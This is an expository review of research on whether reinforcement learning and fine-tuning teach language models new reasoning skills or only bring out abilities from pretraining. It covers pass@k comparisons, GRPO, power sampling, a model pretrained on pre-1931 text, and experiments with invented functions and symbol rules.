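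*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests for dormant skills by training a series of OLMo checkpoints, saved at different points in the model's development, with random and with correct rewards. The earliest checkpoints barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs that started from mid-training checkpoints also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Fine-tuning therefore had to add less information to later checkpoints, and in some runs it had to add none. Because only some of the random-reward runs succeeded even at that stage, a failed run is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

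## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

Training with random rewards can only bring out what a model already does, but correct rewards might teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with k in the hundreds.

### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and geometry with diagrams. In mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In programming and geometry, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger test sets and up to 1,024 on the AIME 2024 contest.

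The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind.

The individual problems follow the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

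Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent without giving the model new ways to reason. In support, they also report that the base model assigns the trained model's answers about the same average probability per token as its own more likely answers. But they checked this on only two problems, and an average over hundreds of tokens can stay high even when a few tokens that the whole solution depends on are improbable.

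They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress. The test set contained 821 similar problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | Test problems, k = 1 | Test problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
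| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms had test scores between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent at k = 256, compared with 69.1 for the base model. This is stronger evidence that training added nothing at that k than that it took something away. A clear loss appeared only as training continued.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts k, so the test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

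### No reward without a success

The main reason for this ceiling is that a model can't learn from a success it never has. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work this out for GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these models. GRPO samples a group of G answers to a problem and gives each a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. It then weights each answer in the update by its advantage:

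Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if every answer succeeds. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

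1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

In a group of eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 57 per cent for a problem that the model solves one time in ten, 7.7 per cent at one in a hundred and 0.8 per cent at one in a thousand. A rare success has a large effect, because a single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each of the seven failures gets about −0.4.

The same arithmetic explains much of the table above. Each training step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so 450 steps came to 460,800 attempts, or about 230 for each training problem. In the test, the base model had slightly more, at 256 attempts per problem. Training therefore probably found few solutions that the base model would miss, unless what was learned on one problem helped with another.

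Yue and colleagues attribute the ceiling to pretraining as well. A language model has far more possible moves to search than a Go program, and pretraining makes the search feasible by steering the model towards sensible text. But pretraining also steers the model away from unfamiliar methods, and most random departures from what it learned produce nonsense that earns no reward.

Training can also make some solutions rarer. Suppose a base model uses one method on 90 per cent of attempts and another on 10 per cent, and only the second solves a certain problem. The base model will almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts. If training on other problems cuts the second method's share to 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. But a loss of variety doesn't seem to fully explain the trained model's lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature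 until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower.

### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely, a sampling program should be able to do the same with the base model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) drew each answer with probability proportional to the fourth power of its probability under the base model, so an answer that was twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

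Lowering the temperature differs from Karan and Du's method, power sampling, because it sharpens the probabilities of individual tokens rather than those of complete answers. Suppose opening A leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two, with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model produces B 84 per cent of the time, because B is the more probable opening. Power sampling produces A 61 per cent of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete answer.

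No program can calculate the new probabilities exactly, since it would have to sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du's program approximates them. It extends the answer by a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. The more probable the new version is under the sharpened distribution, the more likely the program is to keep it in place of the old one. The program repeats the rewriting step ten times per block, so an answer takes nearly nine times as many tokens as usual.

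The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were close to those of GRPO. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems from the Codex study, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

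On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87 per cent of GRPO's gain, and a low temperature alone achieved two thirds. But much of that gain was easy to get, since coin-flip rewards gained 21 points in the experiment with the same model and nearly the same starting score. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a model to approximate the power distribution more closely. The fine-tuned model beat a low temperature only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well.

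Power sampling's advantage mostly disappears on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares power sampling from Qwen3-4B-Base with the same model after GRPO training. On AIME 2024, the trained model scored 23.1 per cent, while the base model scored 9.6 with power sampling and 10.0 with ordinary sampling. On AIME 2025, the trained model scored 22.9 per cent, while the base model scored 13.8 with power sampling and 13.3 when always taking the most probable token.

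Some of this failure comes from the sampler. Under the limit of 8,192 tokens, the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that making the base model's likely answers more likely would reproduce the trained model's results on these problems.

### Steering at the right moments

A base model might be able to check a result or try another approach but seldom do so when it would help. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model. They first sorted the sentences of the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, based on patterns in the model's internal activity. For each kind, they then trained a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step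 when added to the model's internal activity.

The base model writes the hybrid's text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the program identifies the category from the reasoning model's internal activity and adds the matching vector to the base model. When the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids steered the base model at only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

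For four such reasoning models, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base and reasoning model on three mathematics tests. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they closed about 11 per cent. One model of each kind was trained from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61 per cent on MATH500 without help. Guidance from the model trained by reinforcement learning raised this to 82 per cent, while guidance from the distilled model raised it to 66 per cent. On their own, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 96 per cent and the distilled model scored 98.

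Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could instead result from a weakness in how they trained the vectors. The experiment doesn't show that the base model could have done as well by itself, because the reasoning model determines when the vectors are added. That timing affects performance. When Venhoff and colleagues added vectors at random positions, the smaller of the two hybrids they tested did worse than its base model, and the larger closed only 28 per cent of the gap.

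Zhang and colleagues had the base model generate text but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model averaged 10.0 per cent, this hybrid 18.4 per cent and the trained model 19.3 per cent.

Some of the gain came from the trained model's habit of opening with "Alright". Making the base model start the same way raised its score to 13.2 per cent. The other choices were harder to imitate. A rule that inserted "Wait" at likely moments lowered the score to 4.5 per cent, and using the base model's own first choice where the models disagreed gave 14.7 per cent. A typical hybrid answer was about 6,200 tokens long, so 4 per cent of its tokens is about 250 choices, most of them ordinary changes of wording.

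In a separate run with more attempts, Zhang and colleagues found the crossover that Yue and colleagues had reported. The hybrid started slightly behind the trained model but overtook it as the number of attempts, k, grew.

| k | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

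The trained model's pass@k therefore understated how useful its choices were. If training teaches good decisions but also reduces variety, a comparison at large k measures both effects together. The hybrid's lead over the base model at k = 256 is less certain than its lead over the trained model, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. The hybrid also runs both models at every token, so comparing equal numbers of attempts doesn't compare equal amounts of computing.

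### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The most direct objection to the crossing curves is that pass@k counts a correct answer however the model reached it, so even a random guesser does well at large k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from the Qwen model. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning several times for each answer.

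On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers. The gap was less clear on two easier tests, where the base model soon produced sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

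Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and a fifth of attempts use correct reasoning, these come to about +1.5 and −0.4. Training then favours correct reasoning even though the reward doesn't measure it. But if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to favour, so the theorem explains how good reasoning becomes more common but not how a model would discover a new method.

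By contrast, Yue and colleagues checked by hand and found sound reasoning for most of the hardest problems that their base models solved. They also removed the 12 AIME 2024 problems that looked easiest to guess, and the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. However, these AIME checks used a smaller model and the older contest. Wen and colleagues relied on an automatic judge, which might favour the fuller working that trained models tend to write. But they checked some of its verdicts by hand, and the gap remained when they required every verdict on an answer to be favourable.

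In their own training run, AIME 2024 scores began to improve within the first 20 steps. This early gain suggests that the model was learning to use an ability it nearly had already, although the later gains could have another source.

### Longer runs and harder lessons

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that earlier experiments kept to a single subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a drop in pass@k. More training steps alone are unlikely to expand the range of problems a model can solve. When Yue and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and went from 150 to 450 steps, pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9 per cent. If longer training does expand that range, the variety of tasks probably matters too.

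Another approach is to train a model until it can occasionally solve problems that it could not solve before. Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned it on written solutions to 20 to 43 of these, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

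On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, counting each model separately. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

The written solutions came from a teacher model, so the curriculum added outside information. Cai and colleagues didn't test the steps separately, and the solutions may have contributed as much to the gain as the reinforcement learning did. In the earlier study by Yue and colleagues, distillation raised pass@k at every k, but it used far more than a few dozen solutions.

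Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3 per cent of AIME 2024 and 12.2 per cent of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 63.7 per cent of the two contests combined, also within 256 attempts. The prompt or a length limit may have lowered the larger model's scores, in which case some of the apparent expansion could be problems it could already solve under better test conditions. The paper also gives two different single-attempt MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B after the curriculum, 63.9 per cent in one table and 46.1 per cent in another.

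Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained Mathstral-7B without correct demonstrations. Each training prompt contained a problem and a wrong solution to a different problem, written by a smaller model with more mathematical training. Mathstral-7B had to ignore this draft and solve the problem it was given. The test prompts contained no drafts. Deng suggests that the mismatched drafts broadened the range of answers available for reward during training.

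Within 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2025 and 71.7 per cent in AIME 2026, compared with 58.4 and 62.7 per cent for the starting model. A model trained by reinforcement learning without drafts solved 66.9 and 61.6 per cent. Both contests took place after the models' training data ended. But each has only 30 problems, and changing the prompt alone raised the starting model's score on the 2025 contest to 64.2 per cent.

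Deng counts 13 of the 60 problems as created capabilities because the starting model never solved them and the trained model did. For one of these problems, the score at k = 1,024 rose from 0 to 84.4 per cent. That score is an average over two training runs, and it is consistent with two correct answers in 2,048 attempts in one run and four in the other. Guessing at random from 0 to 999 would also give about two correct answers in 2,048 attempts. The higher overall curve is therefore better evidence than the list of newly solved problems, at least until someone checks the reasoning in those solutions.

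### Agents that search in steps

More attempts help less when each step of a task depends on the one before, as in the film director example. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searches, half of which had this dependence. They gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

On 100 questions with dependent searches, the starting model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On 100 questions with two independent searches, the total rose from 82 to 86, again with five gained and one lost. Both models solved 84 of 100 problems in mathematics, a subject the training had left out.

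The curves for dependent searches had the opposite shape from those of Yue and colleagues. The base and trained models were nearly equal on a single attempt, and the trained model's advantage grew with the number of attempts, k. One would expect this if training had widened the range of questions the model could answer. Zhai and colleagues also found that the improvement came more from how the model used the retrieved text than from what it searched for.

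The numbers are small, though. Even on mathematics, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22 per cent of the time, so even a five-to-one split would be weak evidence of a difference.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is firmer. A third model, trained on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the questions with dependent searches. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the third model missed, and missed only one that the third model solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Demonstrations therefore don't always expand what a model can do, and the small set used here seems to have taught a narrower routine.

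### From small models to frontier training

Wen and colleagues note that most published experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters because reinforcement learning is so expensive. The 2026 experiments described here used models with 3 to 8 billion. They also made few attempts at each training problem. Deng's run made 16 and Zhai and colleagues' run made 80, compared with about 230 for Yue and colleagues.

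The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues would have generated under 4 billion tokens even if every attempt had used all 8,192 tokens allowed, which is less than a thousandth of the Olmo 3 reasoning model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 was far larger relative to its pretraining, and developers have since made such runs even larger.

A model can't learn from a group of failures, however large the run, but a larger run has more chances to find a first success. With a thousand times as many attempts per problem, it will find solutions about a thousand times rarer. To reach solutions much rarer than that, it would still need easier tasks that teach the separate steps, as in the trillion-to-one example.

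A better base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so training has more successes to reinforce. Existing tests may also leave it little room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96 per cent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so that test could hardly have shown an increase in the range of problems the model can solve.

The loss of variety could grow or shrink at larger scale. In the run by Yue and colleagues, it grew as training on a single subject continued, and a longer run of the same kind might lose more. Frontier developers can train on many subjects and change the mixture when progress stalls, and small experiments on mathematics provide little evidence of how that would affect variety.

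Repeating the comparison on a frontier model would require a much larger k and access to the model from before reinforcement learning. A training run that makes 100,000 attempts at related problems can learn from solutions that appear only once in 10,000 attempts. A test that gives the base model 1,024 attempts would miss such a solution about nine times out of ten, and the solution would then be wrongly counted as new.

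## Experiments that teach skills absent from pretraining

A limited number of test attempts can't prove that a base model lacks a skill. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining a model on text chosen to exclude the skill, or by inventing a skill that no existing text contains.

### A language model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its 260 billion training tokens come from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases, so they should contain no computer programs or programmers. The team also trained a second model on modern web pages, which include code, using the same architecture and amount of compute.

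They first tested whether such models could learn Python from examples in a prompt. Pairs of vintage and modern models, trained with increasing amounts of compute, attempted each HumanEval problem 100 times after being shown a few randomly chosen Python functions. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

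In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. Ciphers and inverse operations are much older than 1931, so the model could have learned the idea in pretraining and taken the notation from the prompt. But a model might also make a one-sign change by luck in 100 attempts.

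### Teaching the 1930 model to repair software

A developer who publishes as ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face later fine-tuned talkie and its twin on the same 100,000 transcripts of software repair. In each one, an AI agent reads a bug report, runs commands, reads their output and edits the code. The test was 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects, and a repair counts only if it passes the project's tests. ricdomolm's model card for *talkie-1930-coder* (2026) gives results from five test runs, and the card for the twin, *talkie-web-coder*, gives results from three.

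| Pretraining text | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Modern web | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The twin solved only about six more tasks per run than the 1930 model. It should have been far ahead if fine-tuning mainly selected a programmer persona learned in pretraining, because the 1930 model had no such persona to select. The 1930 model also had poorer text to learn from. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that transcription errors made a model learn only 30 per cent as efficiently from machine-transcribed text as from text transcribed by people. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

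A supporter of the selection view could point out that the old texts contain methodical engineers and clerks who follow manuals. Fine-tuning may have built on these characters, and on general skills such as following instructions and continuing patterns. But none of these characters knew Python or could look for bugs in a software project, so the model must have learned those skills from the transcripts, unless examples of them leaked into its pretraining text.

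Levine and colleagues report that the model can give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany because their filter missed some later documents. Those documents might have included a little code, but if they had included much, the vintage models should have managed more than one-line programs and small edits when given examples in the prompt.

The low scores are a more serious limitation. Both models failed more than 94 per cent of the tasks, and they may have solved only the easiest ones, where knowledge from pretraining matters least. The twin may also have learned too little programming from its web pages to have much of an advantage. In the earlier *mini-coder* project, the same developer fine-tuned modern Qwen 3 models with only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on similar transcripts, and they solved 18.6 and 26.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. These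 models were trained on four times as many transcripts, but their much more extensive pretraining probably helped too.

There were also few test runs. The twin solved 23 tasks in two of its three runs, and the 1930 model solved 23 in each of its best two. Each model's runs all tested the same fine-tuned copy, so they don't show how much the score would change if the developer repeated the fine-tuning.

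The fine-tuning dataset was large. Qwen 3 Coder 30B, a much stronger coding model, wrote 400,000 transcripts for *mini-coder*, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. If the transcripts for talkie were about as long, they totaled roughly 1.4 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples. A model could learn a good deal of programming from scratch from that much data. A comparison after a few hundred transcripts would be a better test of selection, because a model that already knew how to program should improve sooner.

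The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a skill for which pretraining supplied no persona, at least at a basic level. It is much weaker evidence about whether a light post-training run on a modern base model does the same.

Levine and colleagues also turned talkie into a chatbot without starting from modern conversations. They first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then trained it on preferences with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But after this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the list format of modern web articles, which suggests that a model can pick up some of a chatbot's style from preference training even if it has never read a chatbot's answers.

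### Combining invented functions

Researchers have tighter control when they invent the skills themselves. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change strings of characters, for example by reordering or filtering them, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. To teach all 25 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they first had the model work through examples with the definitions in its prompt. They then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorize what each function did.

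In the second stage, the model had to apply one function to the result of another, as in func_2(func_16(x)), without seeing either definition. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce its own correct answers.

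| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90 per cent of them right. If combining them took no further skill, it should have solved about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the pairs. It scored less than a third of that, so it mostly lacked the ability to carry the result of one function into the next. Reinforcement learning on pairs taught it to do this, and it also improved on longer combinations than it had practised. Its accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1 to 15 per cent.

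Some of what the model learned also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown, but had never trained on puzzles that combine them, solved 35 per cent of three-step puzzles after reinforcement learning on the string functions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models trained on Countdown itself and found that they could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and produce solutions with new structures. The models learned solutions that divide the work evenly before ones that form a long chain, and some lopsided structures remained difficult.

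Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. The functions were new to the model, but applying one function to the result of another wasn't, since nested function calls are common in computer code. The model already solved about 5 per cent of the three-function problems before this training. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made it apply a familiar procedure to unfamiliar functions. In Li and Liu's terms, that could be elicitation for problems the model already solved occasionally, and capability creation for those it never solved. Yuan and colleagues do report large gains in pass@k on difficult combinations where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero.

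### When small gains multiply

A model can also become able to solve long problems by making fewer mistakes on each step. If mistakes are independent and any one ruins the answer, raising accuracy per step from 80 to 98 per cent raises the success rate on a ten-step problem from about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) to about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰).

| Steps | Success at 80% per step | Success at 98% per step |
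|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 13% |

By pass@k, only the hundred-step problem involves a new skill. The untrained model has about a 90 per cent chance of solving the ten-step problem at least once in 20 attempts, but nobody could draw enough samples to find a success on the hundred-step problem. The model has learned the same thing in both cases, so by this measure, whether its improvement counts as a new capability depends on the length of the problem. It makes more sense to say that training made the model better at steps it could already perform, which made new tasks possible.

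Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of algebra. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested the models on problems with two to five operations. In one system, a state consists of three letters, and the model combines two states by adding their letters' positions in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Another is based on the moves of a Rubik's cube.

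Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those problems at least once in eight attempts, and their success rate on the ones they solved averaged about 60 per cent. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang, Li and colleagues say that reinforcement learning amplifies single steps and creates the capability to solve whole problems.

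Some of these skills may seem new only because testing stopped at 128 attempts per problem. In the paper's own example, a model with 30 per cent accuracy per step solves a five-step problem 0.24 per cent of the time, so it would probably fail all 128 attempts but succeed at least once in 1,000. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

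Practising single steps worked here but not for Yuan and colleagues, probably because adding up a row of elements is familiar from ordinary arithmetic, so the models could already join the steps. The probabilities multiply only if the model attempts every step and passes each result on correctly. Otherwise, improving at single steps helps little. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and used reinforcement learning to train models on each skill separately. In almost all cases, the models could not solve problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

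### A model whose whole pretraining is known

Yuan and colleagues started from a model pretrained on a large part of the web, so they could not rule out that it had learned to combine functions during pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this uncertainty by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented language of 20 symbols, with rules such as "b may become dff". The pretraining text consisted of chains of single steps, each applying a rule to expand a symbol or reversing a rule to shorten the string.

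They then trained the model with reinforcement learning to reduce long strings to a single target symbol. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could earn it with steps that broke the rules. Its answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It used shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in pretraining. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check each shortcut. Valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of training updates, and the model then reused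 them on other problems.

Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. It trains the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including any wrong step that didn't prevent the answer from being correct. GRPO also learns from failed answers, so it makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failed answers than in successful ones. This difference may help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly in the experiment with string functions.

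The shortcuts are the clearest case here of reinforcement learning producing a method that was absent from pretraining. However, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time if it had been allowed more than 256 tokens. It lacked a method short enough to solve them within that limit.

The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, emerging reliably only when the pretraining text contained long runs of shortening steps. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of shortening steps about the same but made fewer of them consecutive, reinforcement learning produced far fewer shortcuts. They describe the base model as supplying weak ingredients that reinforcement learning builds into procedures.

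A second experiment suggests that the result isn't limited to tiny models. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, using unfamiliar names for the operations and demonstrating only single steps. At four levels where solving a problem with single steps would exceed the limit, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in 16 attempts. Before that training, the model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine cases, the trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

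### Where the first combination comes from

Two other controlled studies found no such invention. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The team taught one copy of the model to reason forwards from the start, another to reason backwards from the result, and a third to do both regardless of the problem type.

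Krishnamurthy and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems. The copy that knew only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60 per cent, and the copy that knew only backward reasoning at about 50 per cent. Each barely improved on the type of problem that didn't suit its method. The copy that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, mainly because it learned which method to use for which problem. They saw no new method emerge in any copy.

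Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write programs that transform grids of coloured squares, using 119 basic operations. The base models solved none of the tasks in 64 attempts. Even after the models were fine-tuned on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no working program for tasks that required two, but 250 supervised examples of such programs raised pass@64 from 0 to 33.6 per cent.

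The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Some two-step programs can be learned as a single operation. Mirroring a grid in both directions, for instance, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programs with such shortcuts, its pass@64 was 0.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent when it trained on programs that required both steps. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing measurable at 256 or more.

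These results seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning taught combination and supervised learning did not, but the studies differed in the models' starting abilities and in the supervised data. Llama already succeeded at some combinations of string functions, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. Ma and Anand's models never combined two operations correctly, so every reward was zero until someone supplied examples. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't produce the first correct combinations in either study. For supervised learning, Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own outputs, while Ma and Anand's examples came from outside the model.

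Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts are harder to fit into this pattern, because no one demonstrated them. But the model's training included many problems it could already solve one rule at a time. Shortcuts could have earned rewards on these easier problems first and spread to the harder ones later. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' training put less pressure on their models to develop another method. Their runs also lasted at most 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts took more than 5,000 updates to become common.

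### Thin layers over old abilities

Fine-tuning may work differently when pretraining has already taught something close to the required skill. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some by converting a program directly into model weights and trained others on strings from artificial grammars.

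One of Jain and colleagues' models could count how often a letter, say "a", occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the training data, the count of "b" always exceeded the count of "a" by the same number. A model can get those examples right by counting "a" as before and adding that number, but this fails on strings where the difference varies. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

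Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually added a wrapper and seldom changed the ability underneath. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the original behaviour. When a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost an ability, a few steps of training on the original kind of data revived it, much faster than learning it from scratch. A language model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose.

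This is strong evidence for the selection view, but only for the conditions tested. The experiments used small datasets and low learning rates, and the wrappers formed where the model had a relevant ability to build on. The paper also counts an ability as present if a simple linear calculation can read the right answer from one of the network's inner layers, even if the model never outputs that answer. By this standard, a model can have many more skills than pass@k would detect.

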